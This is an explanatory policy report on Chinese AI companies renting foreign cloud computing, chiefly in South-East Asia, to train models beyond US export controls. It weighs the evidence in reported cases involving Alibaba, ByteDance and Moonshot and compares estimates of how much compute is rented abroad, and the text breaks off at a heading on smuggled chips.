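# Renting foreign cloud computing to train AI models beyond the reach of domestic rules

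## What does it mean to train a model on a rented foreign cloud?

Offshore training means training an AI model on computers outside the developer's home country, where it has its headquarters. The country where the computers are located is called the host country. The developer usually rents the computers. It sends its data and software to a data centre there over a network, runs the training and copies the finished model home.

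US export controls made the practice a political issue. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. According to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), some Chinese companies, apparently including Alibaba and ByteDance, have instead trained models on such chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, responded with a rule on this kind of rental, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

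Renting foreign chips also matters to the debate over frontier licensing, which would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing a model above some level of capability or computing power. If a Chinese company can use restricted chips by renting them in Malaysia, perhaps a developer elsewhere could avoid needing a licence in the same way. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the developer rents, from whom, and whose rule it hopes to avoid.

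### The training run

The models at issue are large neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection. During training, the network processes an enormous quantity of text, images or other examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and most computationally intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower datasets and feedback on its answers, which takes a lot of human labour and a moderate amount of computing. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages. A developer could also do one stage abroad and another at home, so a news story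 that a company "trained abroad" may refer to either stage.

A training run needs chips, data, software, skilled staff and electricity. Data and software can be sent over a network, and the developer's engineers can log in from their own offices while the data centre's technicians maintain the machines. The chips are harder to move because they need a building with a large power supply and cooling. Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that training a large system required chips in one physical place. Developers have since made progress in spreading training over several data centres, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but each of those centres is still on some state's territory.

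Training produces a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a ten-gigabit connection could send it to the customer's home country in about half an hour. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that trained models, like data and algorithms, are hard to control because people can share them easily and use them without depriving anyone else. They consider chips much easier to control.

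### Units of computing power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Legal duties for developers often begin at a set number of FLOP, called a compute threshold.

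An H100-equivalent expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would supply the same computing power. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, converts between chips by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform at its peak. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's chipmakers had supplied a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents by early 2026.

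Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in American export rules, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts that at almost ten times the export-control threshold. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP for a data centre's restricted customers, or about 760 H100s.

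FLOP measures the total amount of computation, whereas the other two units measure speed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cluster a tenth of that size would need about 290 days. A threshold in FLOP therefore applies to a particular training run, while one in TPP applies to the size of the cluster the customer can use.

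### Who owns, operates and uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models. Heim and colleagues explain that developers rent because data centres cost a great deal up front and large operators run them more cheaply. Rental contracts differ in ways that matter legally.

The basic form is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer runs its own software on servers that somebody else owns and maintains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes it in roughly this way. The provider may be a large company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Unlike someone paying to use a finished chatbot, an IaaS customer decides what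 the machines compute and can train its own model. A reseller may also buy capacity from the provider and sell it on, in which case the company that runs the machines may have no direct dealings with the company that uses them.

A larger customer can lease a whole cluster, a set of chips wired together to work as one machine. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. The provider still owns, physically holds and operates the chips. But a contract that long probably covers most of the chips' useful life, so a customer with sole use of a cluster has nearly everything else an owner would want.

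Under colocation, the data centre company is closer to a landlord. It rents out space, power and cooling, while the tenant or a third party owns the servers. If a third party owns them, one company provides the building, another provides the chips, and a third trains the model.

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Operator of the chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| IaaS | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Many customers, each with a share |
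| Long lease of a cluster | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | One customer, for years |
| Colocation, tenant's own servers | Tenant | Usually the tenant | Tenant |
| Colocation, third party's servers | Third party, such as a neocloud | Usually the third party | The third party's customer |

American export law before November 2026 depended heavily on who owned the chips. An exporter already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) in China. A Chinese company could not avoid this requirement by putting its own servers in a Malaysian colocation hall. But if a Malaysian company owned the servers and the Chinese company used them over a network, export law generally did not prevent this. Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*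 (2026), trace the gap to a definition of "export" that officials wrote with physical shipments in mind.

### Where a state can attach a rule

A state can regulate a training run through rules on the chips, the data centre or cloud provider, the developer, or the sale or use of the finished model.

Chips are well suited to regulation. Sastry and colleagues argue that authorities can detect large clusters, measure their computing power and deny access to particular users, and that very few companies can make the best chips. A state with power over one of those companies can set conditions that still apply after the chips are sold. American export rules, for example, also cover re-export to another country and transfers within the country that received the chips.

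More than one state may have a legal claim over a data centre. The host country has one because the building is on its territory. The operator's home country may have another, since international law lets a state regulate its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that the 18% with American operators accounted for 48% of the total investment. The data come from public announcements up to 2024, and many projects had no identifiable operator, so the shares are rough. The paper also distinguishes a legal claim from actual control, which depends on enforcement power and on whether the company cooperates.

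The usual rule for cloud providers is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty to establish who is renting. Heim and colleagues think providers could do more. From billing records and basic data on hardware use, a provider could probably tell a large training run from other work and estimate its size, though it could not check what data went into the model without access to the customer's files. The legal basis of the remote access rule of November 2026 is control over American chips, but the owner or operator of a foreign data centre may need a licence, depending on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

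A rule on the developer, such as frontier licensing, binds the company itself. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), developers would need government authorisation to train potentially risky frontier systems, and only those that submit to oversight would get it. A compute threshold would exempt smaller developers.

Last, a state can regulate the model in its own market, wherever the training took place, but by then the model already exists. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives an example of a resulting problem. If a developer trained a model on the personal data of EU residents, the training probably broke EU data protection law, but it is unclear what a European regulator should do about someone else who later adapts that model for a local purpose.

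In an invented example, Alder is an AI developer with its headquarters in Norland. It trains its models in a Norland data centre, on American chips, and sells them to Norland customers. Norland then introduces a licence for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and Alder moves its training run to a cluster in Sudland, which it rents from a Sudland company.

The chips are still American, so American export rules still apply, although the United States may treat Sudland more strictly than Norland as a destination. The provider is now a Sudland company, so Sudland's government can enter the building and order the company to hand over its records, but Norland's inspectors cannot. Had Alder rented from the Sudland branch of a Norland cloud company, Norland would have kept some authority over the provider. Alder itself has not moved, so its directors, staff and bank accounts remain within reach of Norland's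 courts. To sell the model in Norland, it must meet the same market rules as before.

So Norland loses its authority over the provider and much of its ability to observe the run. Whether Alder still needs the licence depends on how the law is worded. A law that covers training by any Norland company applies to the Sudland run too, but one that covers "training in Norland" probably doesn't.

### A foreign limit on hardware and a licence at home

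Unlike Alder, the Chinese companies in Southeast Asia are avoiding an American limit on hardware. Chinese law does not oblige Alibaba to respect American export policy, so a Chinese company can rent restricted chips in Malaysia and stay within the law at home, provided it follows any Chinese rules that govern its data and models. Tan reports that the Chinese government has required technology companies to use more domestic chips, but that requirement does not stop them from training models.

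The rentals were not plainly illegal under American law either. In May 2026, Tan called them "perfectly legal". The November rule changed the law for large volumes of computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), considers the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

Alder would be avoiding a rule that its own state places on its conduct. It can get chips, and with a licence it could use as many as it liked at home. It would rent in Sudland to get beyond the reach of Norland's authorities, but renting only partly achieves this, because the company that signs the contract stays in Norland. The United States has no such power over a company in Shanghai, so it has to work through chip exporters and data centre operators in other countries. If those efforts fail, that is weak evidence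 about how well a state could enforce a licence against a company on its own soil.

Some supporters of AI oversight expect developers to move. Heim and colleagues write that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise migrate to places with laxer oversight. But their scheme puts the duties on cloud providers, so a developer can avoid them by changing provider. A developer would have to move the company to avoid a well-drafted duty placed on the developer itself.

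## Which Chinese firms are reported to have trained abroad, and how good is the evidence?

Journalists and officials have named Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, as users of American chips abroad. The evidence that Chinese companies train abroad is good, because people in different parts of the industry describe the practice similarly. The evidence that a particular company trained a particular model in a particular place is weaker. Most of it comes from journalists' unnamed sources, and an American official made the best-known accusation in a social media post.

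A company reported to have rented chips did not necessarily use them for training, because companies also need chips for inference, running a finished model to answer users' requests. A company with customers in Europe, for example, has an ordinary reason to run its model there, regardless of export rules. The number of articles about a case is also a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. A handful of newsrooms, chiefly the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and The Information, did most of the original reporting, and other sites repeated it, sometimes with errors.

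### Hard drives on a flight to Malaysia

The fullest account of a single job is Huang and Lin's (2025) Wall Street Journal report, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases*. In early March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, or some 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers, intending to build a model there and take it home. Their employer had earlier leased servers through a subsidiary in Singapore, but the data centre asked it to work through a local company instead, so it registered one in Malaysia.

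Slashdot, a technology news site, quotes more of the report. The engineers flew because sending that much data over the internet could have taken months. They split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs, after packing them all in one on a trip the year before. They later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. At two bytes per parameter, 400 gigabytes would hold at most 200 billion parameters, so the model was probably not among the very largest.

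In repeating the story, Tom's Hardware took the 80 terabytes to be the amount on each drive and arrived at a total of 4.8 petabytes. Huang and Lin's wording fits a total of 80 terabytes much better. That would be about 1.3 terabytes per drive, an ordinary size.

The sources were involved in the work, so they presumably knew what the servers were for, and they explicitly described training. But the published details do not identify the developer, and outsiders cannot check the account against a contract or a released model. Neither government settled the matter. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to an AFP report in Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). China's foreign ministry said it requires Chinese companies to follow local laws.

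### Alibaba and ByteDance in Singapore and Malaysia

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese technology companies were increasingly training their most advanced models in South-East Asia, according to a summary by Tom's Hardware, *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. The companies leased capacity from non-Chinese operators based in Singapore and Malaysia. Alibaba's Qwen models and ByteDance's Doubao models were allegedly trained at least partly on such clusters. Operators in Singapore told the newspaper that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when the United States stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits.

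Reports differ on which chips the two companies used. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the H20. Tom's Hardware mentions the faster H100 and the older A100, but only as examples of what the law allowed a Chinese company to use abroad. The H20 seems less likely, because an operator in Singapore that could buy better chips had little reason to stock one made for the Chinese market. Semafor may have confused the H20, whose ban raised demand for computing abroad, with the chips used to meet that demand. Neither article gives the size of a cluster or the terms of a lease.

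The operators are well placed to know who rents from them, but they know less about which model a customer is training because they usually cannot see the customer's files. The leases are therefore more certain than the claim about Qwen and Doubao. The Financial Times account is also consistent with a good deal of the work being done in China. Chinese rules keep private data in the country, so a company that wants to refine its model on Chinese users' data has to do so there, even if it trained the base model abroad.

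A larger ByteDance project followed in 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, the company was planning to use about 500 systems in Malaysia with some 36,000 B200 chips, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. The B200 is part of Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation after the H100's. That works out to about 72 chips per system, so each "system" is a whole cabinet of linked chips, not an ordinary server. ByteDance was also in talks about more chips in Indonesia.

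w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) fills in the other parties. A South-East Asian company, Aolani Cloud, would buy the hardware from Aivres, which assembles servers with Nvidia chips, and ByteDance would use it for AI research and development. The Journal's sources were again unnamed people familiar with the matter. Aolani did speak on the record, but its spokesperson said only that the company was then operating hardware worth about $100 million. The reported project was therefore some 25 times the size of Aolani's existing business, and in March 2026 it was still a plan. "Research and development" probably includes training. It could include much else, and ByteDance has more than a dozen AI apps to run.

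Press reports have also linked INF Tech, a Chinese start-up, to chips in Indonesia, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, to chips in Japan. If the reports are right, the practice extends beyond Singapore and Malaysia and includes smaller companies.

ByteDance also has data centres in Kouvola and Lahti, Finland, but they belong to a €12 billion programme to store and process the data of TikTok's European users in Europe (The Next Web, 2026). The description of the programme includes nothing about training models for use in China.

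### What people in the data centre business say

Few people have described the practice under their own names. One is Gary Wojtaszek, a director of GDS Holdings, a large Chinese data centre operator. In a 2026 interview with Asia Times, he said that American rules keep the chips out of China but do not stop a Chinese company from sending its data abroad, training there and bringing the model home. He did not name a customer. He also sits on the board of DayOne, which began as the international arm of GDS and has data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. He is therefore well placed to know how the business works, but he also has an interest in presenting it as normal and hard to stop.

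Similar testimony comes from inside China. In August 2026 the business magazine Caijing published an article, which Wallstreetcn also ran as *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (roughly, "Chinese companies face rising risks in using South-East Asian computing power"). Several people who work in data centres told the magazine that many Chinese AI companies had settled on a compromise known as *wai xun nei tui*, "train abroad, infer at home". The companies do the demanding work of training in foreign data centres, then run the finished models on weaker chips in China. Another person in the industry had spent the previous year or two helping Chinese companies inspect computing centres in South-East Asia.

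The Chinese industry insiders who spoke to a Chinese magazine are also unnamed, but they describe the practice from the customers' side, and their account matches what the operators in Singapore told the Financial Times. An American official might exaggerate the practice to win support for tighter rules, and a data centre operator might do so to attract investors. Chinese insiders have less obvious reason to invent it, since publicity makes an American response more likely.

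### Moonshot, Thailand and Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Its results came close to those of the best American models. Five days after the release, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of distillation, or training its model on the answers of Anthropic's Fable, and made a second accusation about chips.

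Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, quotes the passage on chips, according to which Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is another Blackwell-generation product, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to Chinese companies.

Kratsios stated the acquisition and the access as facts but qualified the purpose with "likely", and the quoted passage refers to Moonshot's models in general, not to K3. Later accounts dropped these distinctions. The Standard's *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*, which carries a Reuters report, says Moonshot used the acquired servers in Thailand, combining the acquisition and access claims. OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* says Kratsios stated outright that Moonshot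 trained K3 in a Thai data centre.

There are some reasons for caution about the post. *Moonshot Owns Secret NVIDIA GB300 Servers and Tapped Thailand's GB300 Stash* (Saleem, 2026) first reported that the government had "solid evidence", then changed this to "information" after Kratsios reworded his post. The phrase was about the distillation, not the chips, but the change suggests that the first version of the post was stronger than Kratsios wished to defend. He also did not name the other party in Thailand. According to a Bloomberg report described in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), he had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules.

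Other sources support parts of the accusation. *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* (The Information, 2026) cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Two of them added that the company wanted more for its next models. According to The Next Web, a person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company had a channel to Blackwell chips through South-East Asia, without saying whether it rented or bought them. Kratsios is the only source for the claim about Thailand.

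Bloomberg also found that much of K3's training may have taken place on other machines. It reported that Moonshot trained the model on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors. Several sources identified the chips as H200s, the most powerful of the generation before Blackwell. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement as a whole, and it would not say which chips it had provided. The cluster's location is unclear. The United States had by then cleared the H200 for export to China, so the chips could have been there legally. They could also have been abroad, since Chinese cloud companies sometimes rent foreign-owned chips in other countries and lease the capacity to customers at home.

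It is also unclear which stage of training would have used the Thai chips. Saleem writes, without giving a source, that Chinese engineers often take a partly trained model abroad and improve it there by reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the developer rewards good answers. The Financial Times describes the opposite order, with the base model trained abroad and some of the refinement done in China. Either order would fit what is known about K3. Moonshot probably did use Blackwell chips in South-East Asia for some of its work, but it is uncertain how much of K3, if any, it trained there.

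Moonshot did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's remarks "entirely unfounded" and otherwise spoke about China's respect for intellectual property and its progress in AI. The next day, according to Caijing, the foreign ministry objected in general terms to turning technology and trade into political issues. Neither statement addressed the chips in Thailand.

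A BIS spokesperson then confirmed to The Information that the agency was formally investigating whether companies such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips (*U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, 2026). This shows that the agency took the suspicion seriously, though it had not yet reached a finding.

### Moonshot's search for more chips

Reports from autumn 2026 concern Europe. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes a CNBC report of 5 November that Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips. It wanted them mainly for inference but was also interested in training capacity. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes the same search and identifies the intended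 providers as neoclouds.

These reports describe talks, mostly about running models rather than training them. They are evidence that Moonshot was looking to rent computing power abroad and was willing to look well beyond South-East Asia, but not that it trained anything in Europe.

Another deal apparently got further. Two people told The Information that Moonshot had given up a $150 million agreement to use Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia (*China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, 2026). It did so in the week the United States announced its rule on remote access. Moonshot could have used the chips for training or inference, and the cancelled deal is not evidence that it had done either in Indonesia. The report does suggest that the company had been arranging foreign capacity on a serious scale and saw the new rule as a real obstacle.

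### Renting abroad, smuggling, and renting smuggled chips

Smuggling, unlike renting abroad, brings the chips themselves into China without the licence that American law requires. Stanciuc reports that in August 2026 the enforcement arm of BIS was drawing up separate lists of countries with black markets that move chips into China and countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because remote use was not then illegal.

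Some countries could appear on both lists. Kratsios said that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand, which is also home to SiamAI, a company facing American accusations that it sent $2.5 billion worth of AI technology on to China. SiamAI says it exported no AI servers to China and complies with American law, according to Reuters' *Thailand's SiamAI Denies Exporting US AI Servers to China* (2026). In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in March 2025 over servers that went to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Local media linked the case to DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, but the Singaporean government said it did not know where the servers had ended up.

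DeepSeek is usually the exception in accounts of offshore training. According to Tom's Hardware, it stockpiled Nvidia chips before the American ban and kept training in China. In February 2026 an American official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, which could mean a breach of export controls. If so, the breach would probably lie in how DeepSeek obtained the chips, and the case would not be evidence of training on foreign clouds.

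Moonshot itself made a domestic deal of this kind, according to financing documents that Bloomberg reported on 10 November 2026. The documents describe a rental contract signed in August. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), the contract covers 32 servers with B300 chips, also Blackwell-generation, in Qingyang, a city in western China. Moonshot was to pay 432 million yuan (about $65 million), which Bloomberg estimated at roughly 350% above the going US rate.

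The servers belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website presents it as a drone distributor. It borrowed 200 million yuan from a bank to buy them, and pledged the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. The seller deals mainly in alcoholic drinks. The documents do not show how the seller obtained the servers, and Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had an American export licence for them.

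Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the owner of the servers and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Somebody may have corrected a false entry or removed a true one. Nvidia said the companies involved are not its customers, and Super Micro, which made the servers, said it does no business with them.

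Documents are normally better evidence than unnamed sources, and these include a price, a place and a number of machines. But a borrower wrote or supplied them to get a loan, and a contract with a famous customer is good collateral, so an entry could be false. Even a genuine contract would not be evidence about K3, which Moonshot had released the month before. At eight chips per server, it would also cover only 256 chips, compared with 20,000 in the cluster from Alibaba.

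The Qingyang deal looks much like the leases in Malaysia, with one company owning the servers and another paying to use them. The legal difference is that an operator in Malaysia could buy its chips lawfully, whereas nobody could lawfully bring B300s to Qingyang without an American licence, regardless of who used them afterwards.

Renting abroad could also break the law. Caijing mentions companies on American blacklists that rent controlled chips without permission, and customers that hide behind a shell company or give a provider false documents. According to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal saw no apparent breach of the law in the 2025 Malaysian trip, and Tom's Hardware describes leases like Alibaba's and ByteDance's as legal at the time. Kratsios's further accusation, that Moonshot "acquired" GB300 servers, is a harder case. If it did, whoever supplied them needed a licence, even if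 the servers stood in Thailand, because Moonshot has its headquarters in China, but using somebody else's GB300s in Thailand was probably lawful at the time.

### What the cases have in common

The table grades each case by its best source. "Named official" means a public statement by an identifiable person in government, and "unnamed" means people a journalist spoke to but did not identify.

| Case | Best evidence | Training or inference | Company's response |
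|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified developer, Malaysia, March 2025 | Unnamed, directly involved | Training | Developer not identified |
| Alibaba and ByteDance, Singapore and Malaysia, 2025 | Unnamed, including operators | Training | No denial known |
| ByteDance, Malaysia, 2026 | Unnamed; provider on record about its own size only | Planned research and development | No denial known |
| Moonshot, Thailand, by July 2026 | Named official; unnamed support for a South-East Asian channel | "Likely" training | No immediate reply; embassy rejected the accusations in general |
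| Moonshot, Europe, autumn 2026 | Press reports of talks | Mainly inference | No denial known |
| Moonshot, Indonesia, November 2026 | Unnamed | Unclear; deal cancelled | No denial known |
| Moonshot, Qingyang (inside China), August 2026 | Financing documents | Unclear | Denied |

The only case with documents is the one inside China, which is also the only one the company itself has specifically denied. No lease, invoice or provider's log has become public for the foreign cases. This is not very surprising, because the contracts are private and both sides have reason to keep quiet. The customer might lose access to the chips if the deal were publicized, and the provider depends on American suppliers. Without such records, a specific claim such as "Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand" deserves much less confidence than the general claim that Chinese companies have trained models in South-East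 Asia.

In the foreign rentals, someone else held the chips, and the Chinese customer supplied the data and the engineers. No report describes a customer moving its headquarters to the host country, though the developer in the 2025 Malaysian case registered a company there. That case is the only one with a detailed account of the journey, in which four people carried the data in their luggage.

In these accounts, Chinese companies train abroad because they are short of high-end chips. Experts quoted by Caijing say that China has plenty of low-end and mid-range computing power but too little of the high-end power that very large models need. The operators' remark that demand rose after the H20 ban is consistent with this, as is the high price in Qingyang. Nobody has reported that a Chinese company went abroad to train a model that its own government had forbidden. Chinese rules on private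 data instead bring some of the work back to China. When reporters asked about the Malaysian trip, Beijing defended its companies' freedom to work with other countries in the region.

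## How much computing power do Chinese firms rent abroad?

The two fullest estimates put the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is roughly a twentieth of the computing power in all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The deals with published chip numbers come to much less. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have 36,000 B200 chips, and Tencent arranged to use 15,000 in Japan, according to Tan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If each B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, they add up to about 130,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the million is based on vaguer reports and on assumptions about deals that nobody has found.

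### Why nobody has a count

Cloud companies rarely name their customers, and before November 2026 no American rule required them to report how much computing power they rented to Chinese companies. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026), Aqib Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, knew of no provider that had given the figure to the US government either. Stanciuc reported that American officials began to map the practice only in August 2026, and a list of countries does not show how much computing power Chinese companies rent.

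The November rule may produce better figures. Foreign data centres that already rent more than the rule's limit to Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop, according to 정 (2026), in *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (roughly, "46% of China's AI computing power depends on Nvidia chips"). The US government should learn something from the licence applications, but not much about providers that stay below the limit or ignore the rule.

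Nvidia's accounts are little help in estimating how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad, because the company reports revenue by the customer's billing address. Singapore's share is about 22%, but according to Wallstreetcn, more than 99% of the chips billed there go elsewhere.

Smuggling leaves more evidence than legal rental does, because prosecutors publish indictments and smuggled servers have to cross a border. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nobody can run this check on rented chips, because only data crosses the border.

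The Carnegie Endowment paper says that Chinese companies probably use data centres in the United States too, but that much less is known about this. Tan thinks they prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

### Adding up China's chips

Zakaria tried to count all the computing power available to China. Sales data and company reports gave him fairly firm figures for legal imports (about 460,000 H100-equivalents) and for chips made in China (about 904,000). He estimated rented chips with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and adds up the total. The median was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

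Zakaria started from a list of clusters and gave each a range of possible sizes. INF Tech's range was narrow because its chip count was known. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. He used tender documents and press reports to make allowances for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then multiplied the result to account for undiscovered rentals. There is no good way to check that multiplier. Zakaria considers neoclouds the least understood part of the market. He had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing them for capacity, but did not know how many neoclouds had agreed.

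In an estimate published in October 2026, the Institute for Progress put rented foreign computing at 23% of China's total in 2026 and possibly 32% in 2027, according to Garcia Herrero (2026) in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. 정, relaying a Wall Street Journal report on the same estimate, gives 24% for 2026, a difference probably due to rounding. The Institute expected rented computing to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, and China's total to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. Rental would supply more than 40% of the growth in the total. About 65% of the 2027 total would run on American-designed chips, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site.

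The 2027 forecast assumes that the trend from before the November rule will continue. If the rule works even moderately well, the forecast will be too high.

| Source of computing power | ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | Institute for Progress, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million (36%) | About 1 million (23–24%) |
| Smuggled into China | 0.45 million (16%) | About 1 million (22%) |
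| Legally imported or made in China | 1.36 million (48%) | About 2.5 million (the remainder) |
| Total | 2.8 million (range 1.8–4.8 million) | 4.6 million |

The two estimates of rented computing power are almost the same, but one is over a third of China's total and the other is under a quarter. The Institute's total is much larger, partly because it is for a later date. A few months make a difference because the stock of AI chips is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. A percentage is therefore of little use for judging how much Chinese companies rent unless the total and the date are given with it.

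In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated China's total from the amount of work its AI systems do. He calculated that inference requires the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. He estimated that inference chips are busy about 55% of the time, so the work takes some 431,000 of them. He added 128,000 for training. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any given moment, which gave a total of 2.8 million. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

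The matching totals are weaker confirmation than they seem, even though Corvino and Zakaria did not compare notes until each had finished. Corvino divides by 20% to allow for idle chips, but he had already raised the figure he divides for the same reason. Dividing only the computing that is actually running, about 270,000 H100-equivalents averaged over the year, by 20% would give about 1.4 million. His method also does not distinguish chips in Malaysia from chips in China, so it gives no separate figure for rental.

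### Between 670,000 and 9 million

King sets bounds on how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. For the upper bound, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million, and also excluding the chips set aside for American frontier developers leaves about 11 million. After reviewing the smaller buyers, King estimates that about 9 million are available for commercial rent.

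That figure measures what is on the market, so Chinese companies could reach it only by renting every one of those chips. The lower bound of 670,000 comes from journalists' reports of what Chinese companies rent, and King thinks the true figure is probably near it if the reports are accurate.

King also calculates from Epoch AI's data that US-headquartered clouds hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, or 80%. This is approximate because the 16 million in the upper-bound calculation includes a category of "other" buyers that King had not yet sorted out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* points out that the big cloud companies rent out only part of their computing power, and that Google's own TPU chips alone come to almost 4 million H100-equivalents.

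Still, the American clouds hold enough computing power that any estimate based on press reports could be far off. If Chinese companies rented just 5% of it, they would have 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than King's lower bound for the total. The four companies that declined to answer Zakaria could resolve much of the uncertainty by answering.

### Smuggled chips as a comparison

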